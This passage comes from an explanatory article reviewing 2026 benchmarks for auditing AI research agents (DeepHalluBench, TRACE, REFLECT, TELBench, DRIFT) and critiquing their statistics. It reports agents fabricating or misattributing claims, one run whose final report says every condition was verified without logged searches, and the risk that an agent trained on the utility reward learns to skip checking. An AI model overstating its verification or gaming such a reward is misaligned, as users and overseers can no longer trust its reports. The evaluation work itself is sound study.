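The 100 queries are also atypical. Zhan and colleagues ran 322 candidates from three benchmarks through a research agent and kept the 25 from each benchmark with the highest hallucination scores. They made the other 25 by changing a detail in solvable questions so that they no longer had an answer. In one, they changed a footballer's zodiac sign from Taurus to Scorpio. A person then spent about half an hour on each altered question to confirm that it had no answer.

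The rates below therefore reflect a stress test, not everyday use. The selection may also have favoured queries on which the auditor raises false alarms, because it relied on the auditor's own scores. One published account says Gemini produced the trial runs, while another names two open-source agents that are not among the six. If it was Gemini, the selection probably made its results look worse than its competitors'.

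The planning column in the table is the sum of the intent and propagation scores. The overall score is the average of the four class scores. Grok has no overall score because its page doesn't show its plans. The separate rates for Grok and Salesforce come from the paper's first version.

| Agent | Grounding | Ignored evidence | Planning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.155 |
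| Qwen | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.156 |
| Gemini | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.175 |
| Salesforce | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.185 |
| Perplexity | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.208 |
| Grok | 0.27 | 0.48 | – | – |

All six agents often made unsupported or wrongly cited claims, and four of them scored too close together on grounding to rank. The agents differed much more in planning. OpenAI's agent neglected 4% of sub-queries, while Gemini and Perplexity each neglected 19%. Salesforce's agent scored low on ignored evidence, possibly because it retrieved fewer relevant pages and so had fewer to ignore.

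The first version of the paper also reports accuracy on the 50 queries that call for a short answer, half of which had no answer. Salesforce's agent had the highest overall accuracy, 40%, ahead of OpenAI's at 28%, but it got none of the answerable queries right. It reported that 80% of the queries had no answer, which was correct for 20 of the 25 unanswerable ones. OpenAI's agent got 28% right in both halves.

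### Do early errors spread?

Zhan and colleagues argue that one hallucination can lead to further errors. They link two errors if a later unsupported claim follows logically from an earlier one, or if an action builds on a hallucinated claim. They then trace each chain back to the error that started it. Only Gemini, OpenAI and Salesforce reveal enough of their runs for this analysis.

For Gemini and OpenAI, more than 57% of the source errors occurred in the first third of the run. Chance could produce almost the same figure, because the source of a chain is by definition its earliest error. If two errors fall at random points in a run, the earlier one lands in the first third 56% of the time (1 − (2/3)²). Sources will therefore tend to come early even if early errors aren't especially harmful.

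A logical link between two claims doesn't prove that one caused the other either. If an agent writes an unsupported figure in its notes and repeats it in the report, the second claim follows from the first, but the agent may have misread the same page twice rather than copied its notes. Actions based on hallucinated claims are better evidence that hallucinations spread, but they were rare. They made up 1.2% of actions for Gemini and 0.6% for OpenAI, or about two actions for Gemini and one for OpenAI in a run of 155.

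Salesforce's agent had a different pattern, with more than 40% of its errors in the last third. When the team replaced the agent's GPT-4o model with GPT-5 on 20 queries, that share barely changed, from 43.4% to 42.7%. This suggests that the pattern depends more on the agent's design than on the model, though 20 queries is a small sample.

### One score for the whole run

Chen and colleagues wanted to counter what they call the "high-score illusion", in which an agent gets credit for a right answer however badly it did the research. Their framework, TRACE, gives each run a utility score:

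U = A × √(E × C)

A is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. E is efficiency and C is cognitive quality.

Efficiency is (1 + 0.05 ln T) / (1 + ln K), where T is the number of steps and K is the total cost of the actions. An action's cost rises by up to 50% if neither it nor the previous action brought new information. The auditor counts a search result as new information only if it is closer to the reference answer than everything the agent found before. The paper doesn't list the cost of each action. If every action had a cost of 1, a ten-step run without any waste would have an efficiency of 0.34, far below the published averages of 0.68 to 0.90, so the real costs must be much smaller.

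Cognitive quality is the average of two scores, grounding and robustness. For grounding, an NLI model estimates the probability that the cited evidence supports each claim in the final answer, and the score is the geometric mean of those probabilities. Three claims with probabilities of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.01 get a score of 0.21, whereas the ordinary average would be 0.64. Robustness measures how quickly the agent recovers from misleading information that the benchmark's designers planted. The score is e^(−0.1d), where d is the average number of steps before the agent finds something new and relevant. An agent that needs three steps scores 0.74.

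Chen and colleagues chose the geometric mean so that one serious weakness would pull down the whole score, but it only partly does so. Because C averages grounding and robustness, high robustness can make up for missing evidence. A correct answer with no support gets a utility of √(0.9 × 0.45), or 0.64, if efficiency and robustness are both 0.9.

TRACE also measures how much guidance an agent needs. It gives the agent the opening part of a known solution and looks for the smallest share that lets the agent succeed in at least 90% of its attempts, called the minimum hint rate. If a solution has ten steps and the agent needs the first two, its hint rate is 0.2. The measure can separate agents that fail almost every task on their own. On 50 very hard tasks, the open agents AgentFounder and DeepSeek-V3.1 each solved 4% unaided, but their average hint rates were 0.22 and 0.35. But an agent that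 would have taken a different, equally good route may get less help from the hint, so it may appear less capable than it is.

The next table shows results on the 500 main tasks of DeepResearch-Bench, the team's own benchmark. Two unrelated benchmarks, including FutureSearch's, have almost identical names. The table's last column is accuracy multiplied by utility.

| Agent | Accuracy | Utility | Efficiency | Grounding | Hint rate | Accuracy × utility |
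|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 78.2% | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.15 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.4% | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.12 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 65.8% | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| WebSailor-V2 | 62.5% | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| AgentFounder | 60.1% | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.22 | 0.49 |
| ReSum | 58.8% | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| GLM-4.5 | 55.2% | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.41 | 0.34 |

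Of the five open agents, DeepSeek ranks first in accuracy but fourth in utility, while AgentFounder ranks third in accuracy and first in utility. Chen and colleagues take such reversals as proof of the high-score illusion.

The published averages can't follow the formula as written, though. A wrong answer should have a utility of 0, so an agent that is right 60.1% of the time could average 0.81 only if some of its runs scored above 1. The averages most likely cover only correct runs. Counting the wrong ones as 0 gives the last column, in which AgentFounder ties with WebSailor-V2 and Gemini loses its lead over OpenAI. The reversal involving DeepSeek remains, since it still comes fourth among the open agents.

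### What the single score hides

DeepSeek's low utility comes mostly from inefficiency rather than unsound research. Its grounding score is 0.90, not far below AgentFounder's 0.95, but its efficiency is much lower. If the formula is applied to the average scores, the gap in efficiency puts AgentFounder 14% ahead, and the gap in cognitive quality adds only 3%. That inefficiency may matter to a company that pays for every search, but it matters much less to a reader deciding whether to trust the report.

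The overall score in DeepHalluBench has a similar problem. Even the grounding score, which covers only one of the four classes, combines fabrication and misattribution, which the second round of checking was meant to separate. OpenAI and Perplexity both have a grounding score of 0.22, but OpenAI's agent fabricated 15% of its claims and misattributed 7%, while Perplexity's fabricated 10% and misattributed 12%. The overall score then averages all four classes, which gives a percentage point of fabricated claims the same weight as a percentage point of neglected sub-queries, for no obvious reason. Small revisions can also change the ranking. In the paper's first version, Qwen had the best overall score, at 0.149, but in the latest version it has 0.156 and OpenAI leads by about 0.001.

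A single score lets a developer compare many versions of an agent quickly, and including accuracy in that score keeps an agent from looking good merely because it says little. Chen and colleagues found that the separate measures rank the agents differently, and concluded that only a combined score gives a full assessment. But a developer needs to see where the measures disagree to decide what to repair.

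The choice of formula would matter even more in training, where Chen and colleagues suggest using utility as a reward. Once the Norvale agent has read "212 km" on the blog, opening the annual report to confirm the figure adds to the cost and probably counts as providing no new information. It may not improve grounding either, because the blog already supports the claim. An agent trained on this reward could learn to stop at the blog and not check the annual report.

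## May 2026: testing auditors on runs with planted errors

Zhan and colleagues tested their auditor's fabrication verdicts on fact-checking datasets rather than on research runs. A more direct test needs research runs with errors in known places. In May 2026, a team from Yale and IBM Research made such runs by planting the errors. *Time to REFLECT* describes the resulting benchmark, REFLECT, and its results for 14 models.

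### What agreement with people leaves out

Researchers often validate a model that grades research reports by checking whether it prefers the same reports as human readers. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) examined this method in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*. Experts ranked sets of three reports on the same computer science question, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored each report for relevance, coverage and citation quality. When two reports were compared, the model's overall scores agreed with an expert's ranking, including ties, 51.6% of the time. Two experts agreed with each other 55.0% of the time, so the model did almost as well as a second expert, but that is a low standard.

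The model's separate scores matched the experts' preferences less well. In a smaller test on topics near the experts' own fields, the coverage score agreed with their overall preference in only 25.0% of pairs and with their ratings of coverage in 58.3%. An overall preference combines many qualities, and the experts weighted them differently. Hwang and colleagues therefore recommend using preferences to compare whole systems, but not to check single reports or measures.

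Preferences are even less useful for testing an auditor. Suppose an expert and a model both prefer a short, sound report on Norvale's cycle paths to a longer one with an invented figure. Their agreement doesn't show whether the model detected the invented figure or just chose the shorter text. Their preference also can't show whether the model would detect the repeated query at step 4, because that error leaves no trace in the report.

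A model can do well at choosing between reports and badly on planted errors. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two reports by different agents. Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 81.9% of the time and a version of Qwen3-235B 81.3%. On REFLECT's report errors, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 24.5% and Qwen3-235B 27.0%. Much of this gap may come from the scoring rules, because REFLECT counts ties as misses. Two whole reports also differ in many ways, any of which can lead a model to the right choice, whereas a REFLECT pair differs in only one passage. The labels in *DeepResearch RewardBench* also came mostly from other models, and people only removed the cases where they completely disagreed.

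### One error at a time

The REFLECT team first compiled 17 types of error from earlier research: four in reasoning, six in tool use and seven in final reports. The paper gives examples of the edits:

| Error | Original | Edited version |
|---|---|---|
| Execution stagnation | After covering one dark matter experiment, XENONnT, the agent searches for another, PandaX-4T | The agent searches for XENONnT again |
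| Shallow reflection | The agent notes that its search was too broad and plans a narrower one | The agent only restates its goal |
| Citation error | Two neighbouring claims cite sources 6 and 7 | The two numbers change places |
| Fabrication | Fertilizing leaves with selenate efficiently adds selenium to crops | "Selenate" becomes "selenite", a different compound |
| Poor expression | A system of equations "admits" infinitely many solutions | "Admits" becomes "admit" |

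To make a pair, the team takes a run or report from a capable agent and checks that the step or passage to be edited doesn't already contain the target error. An editor model receives a definition of the error and rewrites only that part. Automatic filters then discard edits that change nothing important or produce malformed text. Two annotators independently check that the edited version has the error, the original doesn't, and the edit introduced no other major failure. This produced 472 pairs, with 140 reasoning errors, 132 tool-use errors and 200 report errors.

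The annotators agreed with a kappa of 0.86, but their task was much easier than the auditor's. They knew which error to expect and saw both versions side by side, with the changes highlighted. Their agreement is good evidence that the edits are valid examples of their error types, but it doesn't show that a person would find the errors in a run of several dozen steps.

### Results for 14 models

An auditor scores the original and the edited version separately. In the main test on reasoning errors, it reads the whole run and gives marks from 1 to 5 for coherence, factual alignment, information density and synthesis quality. The run's score is the average of these marks. The auditor gets a pair right only if the original scores strictly higher.

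The table shows the share of pairs that ten of the models got right:

| Auditor | Reasoning | Tool use | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 45.7% | 27.3% | 46.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.1% | 50.8% | 38.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 37.1% | 34.8% | 43.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.6% | 20.5% | 24.5% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 26.4% | 54.5% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 25.0% | 20.5% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.1% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
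| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.3% | 53.0% | 35.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0% | 43.2% | 32.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 1.5% | 39.5% |

No model was best in every category. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, led on reasoning errors but was far behind on tool use. GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI built for programming, led on tool use and reports. The team suggests that models optimized for agentic work may make good auditors, but Codex led by only two pairs in each of those categories and did poorly on reasoning.

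Several models were good at detecting when the agent had used the wrong tool. GPT-5.4 got ten of eleven such pairs right, although eleven pairs are too few for a precise rate. Errors about evidence were harder to detect. When a reasoning step invented or omitted evidence, no model got more than 38.0% of the pairs right. For tool-use errors involving a wrong source or a fact that no source contained, Opus 4.7 did best, at 51.9%, and GPT-5.4 reached only 37.0%. These are serious weaknesses in an auditor of research, where the evidence matters more than the choice of tool.

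### Why 50% is not the chance level

These percentages are below 50%, but an auditor that guessed would also score below 50%, because ties count as misses. In this invented example, three auditors each score three pairs. Each cell gives the original's score, then the edited version's score.

| Pair | Auditor A | Auditor B | Auditor C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 4 | 5, 4 | 5, 4 |
| 2 | 4, 4 | 3, 4 | 4, 4 |
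| 3 | 4, 4 | 3, 4 | 4, 4 |
| REFLECT's accuracy | 0% | 33% | 33% |
| Accuracy with half credit for ties | 50% | 33% | 67% |

Auditor A gives every run the same mark and has an accuracy of zero. B and C have the same accuracy under REFLECT's rule, but B gives the damaged run the higher mark twice and C never does. If an auditor gives both runs the same mark in a share t of the pairs and guesses on the rest, its expected accuracy is (1 − t) / 2. With ties on 60% of pairs, that is 20%.

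The main results don't separate ties from wrong preferences, so the 45.7% for GPT-OSS-120B doesn't show how often the model preferred the damaged run. It could have done so in all of the other 54.3% of pairs, which is more often than it preferred the original, or in none of them if they were all ties.

Qwen3-32B got none of the 140 reasoning pairs right, which would be nearly impossible if it had given the two members of each pair different scores at random. The most plausible explanation is that it scored almost every pair as a tie.

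Ties can also hide differences that a model is able to detect. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score chat answers from 0 to 100, and it used only about 20 different values. Of 7,000 pairs of answers, 59.8% tied when GPT-5 scored each answer separately, but only 3.9% tied when it compared the two directly. Where the separate scores tied but the reference labels favoured one answer, the direct comparison picked that answer 78.5% of the time. Many of Landesberg's pairs probably differed by more than a single edited step, so a smaller share of REFLECT's ties may hide detectable differences.

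The strict rule still makes sense for some uses, such as selecting training runs by score, where an auditor that gives sound and damaged runs the same score is no help. But REFLECT's prompts ask for a quality rating, and an auditor may detect a small error without lowering the score. Asking directly for errors might produce better results.

### Judging one step at a time

The team compared judgments of whole runs with judgments of single steps for four models. In the single-step test, the auditor sees the question, every step so far and one candidate for the next step. It rates the candidate's relevance, quality and contribution from 1 to 5 if it has a rubric, and otherwise gives a single mark from 1 to 10. The team tested reports similarly, showing the auditor either the whole text or a single passage.

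Each cell below gives the accuracy without a rubric, then with one. The first two columns of results cover the 140 reasoning errors, and the last two cover report errors.

| Auditor | Whole run | Single step | Whole report | Single passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22.9%, 37.1% | 56.4%, 55.7% | 32.0%, 38.0% | 34.8%, 55.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0%, 24.1% | 55.7%, 55.4% | 12.5%, 32.5% | 23.2%, 56.9% |
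| Qwen3-32B | 0.0%, 0.0% | 34.3%, 21.4% | 14.5%, 39.5% | 37.6%, 45.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.6%, 0.7% | 25.7%, 20.0% | 10.5%, 14.5% | 25.4%, 34.0% |

Every model did better when auditing the smaller unit. GPT-5.4 with a rubric, for example, improved from 37.1% to 55.7% on reasoning errors. This fits FutureSearch's earlier experience that narrow questions about single steps worked better than one request to list the problems in a log.

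But the single-step test gives the auditor a large advantage, because the candidate is always the step that the team edited. In a real audit, nobody knows where the error is, so the auditor has to judge every step and may flag sound ones, which REFLECT's accuracy figures don't measure.

The size of the unit also affects the mark. One bad step in forty may not justify a lower mark for the whole run, even if the auditor notices it, but the same error can justify a much lower mark for its own step. The gain in the table therefore comes from both better detection and a more sensitive scale.

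In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) planted errors, such as a tenfold dose or a skipped laboratory check, in runs by agents that work with medical records. Six open-weight models then decided whether each run contained an error. They always saw the whole run, and only their instructions varied. For errors that left the final answer unchanged, paired discrimination was 0.80 when the models gave an overall verdict, 0.81 when they checked each step and 0.83 when they used a safety checklist. For errors that changed the answer, the overall verdict did slightly better than the other two methods.

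Ghafouri's agents had at most eight rounds to finish a task, so her auditors had much less to read than one that goes through dozens of web pages. Still, her results suggest that telling an auditor to check every step doesn't always help. In REFLECT, most of the gain may come from showing the auditor the right step and grading that step alone.

### Errors that need the whole run

Some of REFLECT's errors were easier to detect in the whole run or report than in smaller units. The team tested GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on each type of error. Judging the whole run worked better for shallow reflection, and reading the whole report worked better for topical misalignment, in which a report drifts away from the question. For example, a paragraph about the software that universities use for online teaching may seem fine on its own, but it is off topic in a report on why Ethiopian universities adopt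 digital tools. Judging smaller units worked better for repeated searches, missing evidence and poor expression.

A single-step auditor also misses failures that depend on later steps. If the Norvale agent writes that it will check the transport department's annual report, the plan is sensible, and the failure shows only if the agent never looks for the report. REFLECT can't test auditors on many failures of this kind, because each planted error sits in one step or passage. It also can't test them on weak plans like those Bosse and colleagues described, which have no single faulty step. An auditor can combine the two methods, as Madvil and colleagues' system did on TRAIL.

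### Rubrics and written reasoning

The rubric improved all four models' results on reports. The largest gain was for Gemini 3.1 Pro on single passages, from 23.2% to 56.9%. A rubric specifies what the auditor should look for, but averaging several marks also makes ties less likely, so some of the gain may simply come from having fewer ties.

On reasoning errors, the rubric helped GPT-5.4 with whole runs, made almost no difference to it or Gemini on single steps, and lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy on single steps from 34.3% to 21.4%. The team thinks weaker models struggle to keep several criteria apart while following a long run. This is plausible, but a poorly matched rubric could have the same effect, because an error that hardly affects relevance, quality or contribution will hardly change the average.

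The team also had auditors write a short analysis before marking. This mostly helped stronger models grade reports with a rubric. When auditors marked runs, the effect was again mixed.

The highest accuracies came from expensive settings in which the auditor wrote out its reasoning and compared the original directly with the edited version. A direct comparison avoids many ties, as in Landesberg's experiment. But an auditor of a real run has no corrected copy to compare it with, so these results are weak evidence about ordinary audits. They are more relevant to choosing between several attempts at the same task.

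### Choosing the best of several runs

REFLECT also tests this kind of choice by grouping an original with four to seven damaged versions. The auditor succeeds only if it gives the original the highest score. Accuracy was lower than on single pairs, and it dropped more for runs, which REFLECT attributes to the difficulty of tracking errors across several long trajectories.

Some of the drop occurs because beating every alternative in a group is harder than beating any one of them, even if the auditor reads each run equally well. An auditor that assigned random scores without ties would win half of all pairs but only between an eighth and a fifth of the groups.

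Tied scores are a problem here too. When Landesberg had GPT-5 choose among four chat answers by scoring each separately, at least two answers tied for the top score in 99% of cases. The model picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for a random choice. Liu and colleagues had better results with research reports. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the best of three reports 91.3% of the time and the best of four 81.3% of the time. GPT-4.1 chose the better report in 91.9% of pairs, but the best report in only 60.1% of groups of three and 57.6% of groups of four.

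Both of these tests use answers or reports that differ in many ways, as real attempts usually do, whereas REFLECT's alternatives are copies of one run, each with a single flaw. This isolates the auditor's sensitivity to specific errors, but it makes the group test a poor guide to how often an auditor would choose well among real attempts.

### Planted and natural errors

The biggest doubt about REFLECT is whether its errors resemble those that agents make. The team matched its error types to failures in real runs, but the editor model wrote the planted examples. In one, it inserted an invented Congressional Budget Office study into a plan for answering a tax question. The insertion split the phrase "U.S. federal taxes", so one sentence ends abruptly after "U.S." and another begins with "Federal taxes". An auditor could mark the plan down for the broken text without doubting the study.

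*CatchBench* (2026), a benchmark of when agent failures become detectable, sets three conditions that address this problem. A planted error should correspond to a documented failure, a simple program should not be able to find it from traces left by the editing, and people should confirm that it is real. REFLECT satisfies the last condition better than *CatchBench* does, since annotators checked all of its pairs. REFLECT's filters also removed formatting artefacts, but the paper describes no test of whether a simple program could find the planted errors. Mohammadi found that some of his planted errors gave auditors an extra cue, because the agent's reply still stated the original refund amount after he had changed the refund.

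REFLECT also leaves the rest of the run unchanged when it plants an error. After a natural error, the agent may retrieve different pages, repeat a false claim or correct itself. A planted error could be harder to notice without these consequences, or easier to notice if it doesn't match the next step.

The original runs may also contain errors, because the team screened them only for the target error at the chosen place. If the team had planted an invented fact at step 5 of the Norvale run, both versions would still have contained the agent's mistaken reliance on the blog at step 3. An auditor that detected the weak source might give both runs the same low score, which REFLECT would count as a miss. For the same reason, a low score for an original isn't always a false alarm.

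Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Counsel*, tested auditors on natural errors instead of planted ones. The auditors were open-weight models that checked each step in runs by customer-support and coding agents, and people reviewed the flagged steps. About 88% of the strongest auditor's flags were in the right place, and about 65% were in the right place and came with a sound explanation. The reviewers did not search for errors the models had missed, so these figures measure only precision.

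### Newer auditors

REFLECT's percentages probably understate what current models can detect, because newer models have replaced the strongest ones it tested. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each reported a mistake in 59 of 60 failed runs by one agent. GPT-5.5 reported one in 54 of the runs, and o3 in 45.

The newer models also reported mistakes in all ten successful runs by the same agent, while GPT-5.5 and o3 each did so in three. Ten runs are a small sample, and the auditors were less likely to flag successful runs by the other agent in the study. Some of the flags may be correct, because an agent can make mistakes and still reach the right answer.

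## June 2026: marking which parts of a run are harmful errors

Whether a flag on a successful run is correct depends on what counts as a mistake in research. An agent that considers three candidates and drops two has done nothing wrong, even though two of its guesses were false. In June 2026, Wang and colleagues published TELBench, a benchmark of 1,000 research runs in which an auditor must distinguish harmful errors from failed searches, tentative guesses and tool failures. They also built an auditor called DRIFT for the task.

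### Exploration and commitment

TELBench uses the span rule from the Norvale example, which depends on whether the agent commits to a claim. If the Norvale agent searches for "Norvale 212 km cycle paths", the number in the query is only exploratory. It becomes a commitment once the agent treats 212 km as settled and uses it in later steps.

The same sentence can therefore be an error in one run and harmless in another, depending on what the agent does afterwards. In one published example, an agent has to identify a snooker match from a description of the players and their scores. In the first span, it names the final of the 2021 UK Championship as a likely match. The experts marked this as an error, although it sounds like a tentative guess, because the agent had not checked the other conditions and never abandoned that match. Another careful reader might have placed the first error later.

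*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses a third label, neutral, to handle exploration. Its annotators marked 8,509 steps from 1,000 runs as correct, neutral or harmful. A dead link or a redundant plan counts as neutral, but repeating a failed action without changing strategy counts as harmful, whereas TELBench treats retries as noise. The 20 models that Fan and colleagues tested as auditors labelled too many steps as correct and had trouble telling neutral steps from errors.

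TELBench auditors also aren't told whether the run succeeded, whereas Liang and colleagues told theirs that the run had failed and had them look for one critical step in it.

### The runs and their labels

The runs come from 465 questions, of which 200 are from BrowseComp and the rest from GAIA and XBench, a set of search questions in Chinese. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each attempted every question in two agent frameworks, MiroFlow and OAgent, which gives 2,790 runs.

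A new span begins when the agent changes what it is looking for, which candidates it is considering, or what it is trying to verify. Retries and reworded queries stay in the same span. The runs in TELBench have 12 spans on average.

Two language models from different companies first proposed errors in each run, with reasons and references to the evidence. This step was designed for high recall. Two experts from a pool of seven then reviewed the run, seeing the question, the correct answer and the spans, with the proposed errors in red. The experts could accept, reject or edit each proposal and add errors of their own.

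The experts found errors in 1,890 runs. To build TELBench, the team removed runs with missing records, unclear span boundaries or errors that no one could confirm from the log alone, and kept 1,000. It classed 600 as easy and 400 as hard because they were longer or had subtler errors. Every run in the benchmark has at least one error, so TELBench can't measure how often an auditor flags errors in a run that has none.

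### Did the models steer the experts?

If the red highlights made the experts read the rest of a run less carefully, the labels would leave out errors that models tend to overlook. An auditor's precision would then fall when it found one of these errors, and an auditor that overlooked the same errors as the two proposing models would look better than it is.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) had 410 crowdworkers tag excerpts from community conversations with themes such as vaccine hesitancy. Workers who saw a model's suggested tags were no faster, but they adopted many of them, which changed the overall mix of tags. Models also scored significantly better when the researchers used these tags as the reference. The effect on TELBench could be smaller, because its annotators were experts and whether a source is missing is less a matter of opinion than the theme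 of a conversation.

Better results come from a task more like TELBench's. Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, gave annotators translations in which a program had already marked suspected errors, again with an emphasis on recall. The time per marked error fell from 71 to 31 seconds, annotation quality stayed the same, and the annotators showed little tendency to accept the program's marks uncritically. But research runs, unlike translated passages, are often too long to reread in full, so highlights probably influence auditors more.

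Fan and colleagues also showed their annotators labels from three models. Two experts labelled each run independently and agreed on 89.1% of steps, with a kappa of 0.767. The final labels matched those of the three models on only 66.9% to 72.1% of steps, which the team takes as evidence that the experts judged for themselves. These figures rule out wholesale copying, but detecting a smaller influence would require comparing the labels with those of people who had not seen the models' suggestions.

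Wang and colleagues publish no agreement statistic for TELBench. The snooker example suggests that experts could disagree about where an error begins. Labelling a few dozen runs without the highlights would show how many errors the proposals caused the experts to miss.

### Errors behind right answers

The 1,890 runs with errors make up 67.7% of the total. The experts found an error in 97.3% of the runs that ended in a wrong answer and in 36.9% of those that ended in a right one. These figures imply that about half of all runs ended in a wrong answer, and that about 500 runs reached the right answer despite an error.

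Errors made up 17.4% of spans in failed runs and 6.3% in successful ones. Fan and colleagues found much higher rates on GAIA, where 62.6% of steps in failed runs and 12.4% in successful runs were harmful. Two of the five agents they tested ran on small models, and their rule marks as harmful every later step that depends on a mistake, including searches that TELBench would not label as errors.

TELBench's experts could see the correct answer, so they knew which runs had failed. They may have looked harder for errors in those runs, which would make the 97.3% too high. They may also have been more lenient towards successful runs, which would make the 36.9% too low.

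### Kinds of error

To classify the errors, the team had three models explain in their own words why each one was a mistake. The team then condensed the explanations into 4,631 short descriptions, clustered them in batches, and edited the result into 18 types of fault in six families. The examples here are invented.

| Family | Faults | Example from the Norvale question |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint handling | Misread, unchecked or relaxed condition; wrong answer format | The agent reports the length at the end of 2023 |
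| Search and retrieval | Goal drift; wrong set of candidates; bad query | The agent considers only paths in the city centre |
| Evidence grounding | Unverified source; misused source; unsupported commitment | The agent accepts 212 km from a snippet |
| Entity mapping | Confused entities; attribute given to the wrong entity; lost context | The agent takes the county's figure for the city's |
| Information processing | Extraction, calculation or aggregation error | The agent adds up the districts incorrectly |
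| Process control | Anchoring on an early idea; poor control of the process | The agent keeps its first figure after finding a better one |

Evidence gaps were the most common problem, but runs with missed checks, a wrong set of candidates, anchoring or misread conditions failed more often than runs with evidence gaps. This makes sense because an unsupported claim may still be true, as in the Norvale run, while an agent that misreads the question is looking for the wrong thing. The association may not be causal, though, because hard questions could cause both the misreading and the failure.

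GPT-5's first errors were mostly about evidence and Gemini's were mostly about constraints, while Claude's were more evenly divided. On GAIA, a larger share of first errors came from processing information the agent had already collected.

Wang and colleagues also labelled each span with one of eight stages of work, such as planning, retrieval or computation. Retrieval was the most common stage, but only 2.9% of its spans contained errors. The rate was 60.5% for spans in which the agent chose or ruled out candidates, and 51.8% for those in which it wrote the final answer. The researchers conclude that agents fail more through how they use search results than through how they search.

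The labelling rule produces part of this contrast. Failed searches and tentative guesses, which are most of what can go wrong during retrieval, don't count as errors under the rule, so a bad query that never turns up the right page can do a lot of damage without being marked as an error span. Only commitments count, and agents usually make those when they decide. A final answer that repeats an earlier error is also labelled an error. The 51.8% is close to the share of runs that failed, as one would expect if most wrong answers count as errors.

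### A taxonomy that includes tool failures

*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a workshop paper from the machine learning conference ICML, gives those retrieval problems more weight. It lists ten types of system-level error, including malformed tool calls, dead links and blocked pages. It also lists eight types of task-level error, including stopping too early, relying on snippets and, for agents that write reports, drifting from the goal. GPT-5 assigned all the labels.

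System-level errors were a poor guide to success. On GAIA, the agent MiroThinker-30B made such errors in 72% of its steps, often because it pasted a web address into the search tool instead of opening the page, yet it answered 63% of the questions correctly. On BrowseComp, only 25% of its steps had such an error, and it answered 17% correctly. The difficulty of the questions explains much of the contrast, but the figures also show that agents can recover from many tool failures. This supports treating these errors as noise, as TELBench does.

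In seven of eight comparisons, the share of runs without a task-level error was within five or six points of the share of right answers. Yu and colleagues take this as confirmation that their taxonomy is valid, but the two shares were bound to be similar because the prompt gave GPT-5 the correct answer and defined success as retrieving everything that matched it. These instructions give an auditor little reason to flag a right answer with bad support, as in about 500 of Wang and colleagues' runs.

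### How DRIFT follows a claim

DRIFT is designed to find such cases. It lists the claims on which the answer depends, checks the evidence for each, and marks the spans that rely on claims that fail this check, rather than judging spans one by one. Its input is only the question and the text of the spans. NJU-LINK's code release, *DRIFT*, removes the labels, stages and summaries before passing the run to any model.

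The Crimean War run is a good illustration. The question asks for the title of an essay that a doctoral student in history wrote in 2008. Among other clues, the author went on to give seven invited talks on the Siege of Leningrad in 2018 and 2019. The run has five spans:

1. The main agent decides to start from the talks and hands the search to a second agent, the worker.
2. The worker receives instructions to look through historians' CVs, faculty pages and event announcements.
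3. The worker reports that the historian Alexis Peri gave seven such talks. The log shows no searches by the worker, and several of the talks' titles don't clearly concern the siege.
4. The main agent accepts the count and adds that it has confirmed Peri's education, the essay and its acknowledgments.
5. The final report gives the right title and repeats that every condition has been verified.

The paper publishes the experts' labels and the spans each auditor flagged, but not DRIFT's intermediate records, so the entries below are reconstructed from its definitions and prompts.

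**The claim ledger.** A model called the Claim Keeper reads the whole run and records the few claims that matter most, usually three to five. Each entry has the form c = (a, i, b, U, τ, σ). For the claim about the talks, it would look like this:

| Symbol | Meaning | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| a | The claim | Peri gave seven talks on the siege in 2018 and 2019 |
| i | Span that introduces it | 3 |
| b | First span in which it has consequences | 4 |
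| U | Later spans that use it | 4 and 5 |
| τ | Type of claim | Evidence |
| σ | Status | Finalized |

The status can also be exploratory, tentative or consequential. If the main agent had only listed Peri as someone to look into, the claim would have been exploratory and could not have led to an error label.

**The support grades.** A second stage, the Support Seeker, searches the run for evidence and gives each claim one of four grades. These examples show what would earn each one:

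| Grade | What the run would contain |
|---|---|
| Direct | Peri's CV, listing seven talks on the siege in those two years |
| Weak | A CV with seven talks, some of them on unclear subjects |
| Missing | The count, with no source for it |
| Conflicting | A CV that lists only four talks |

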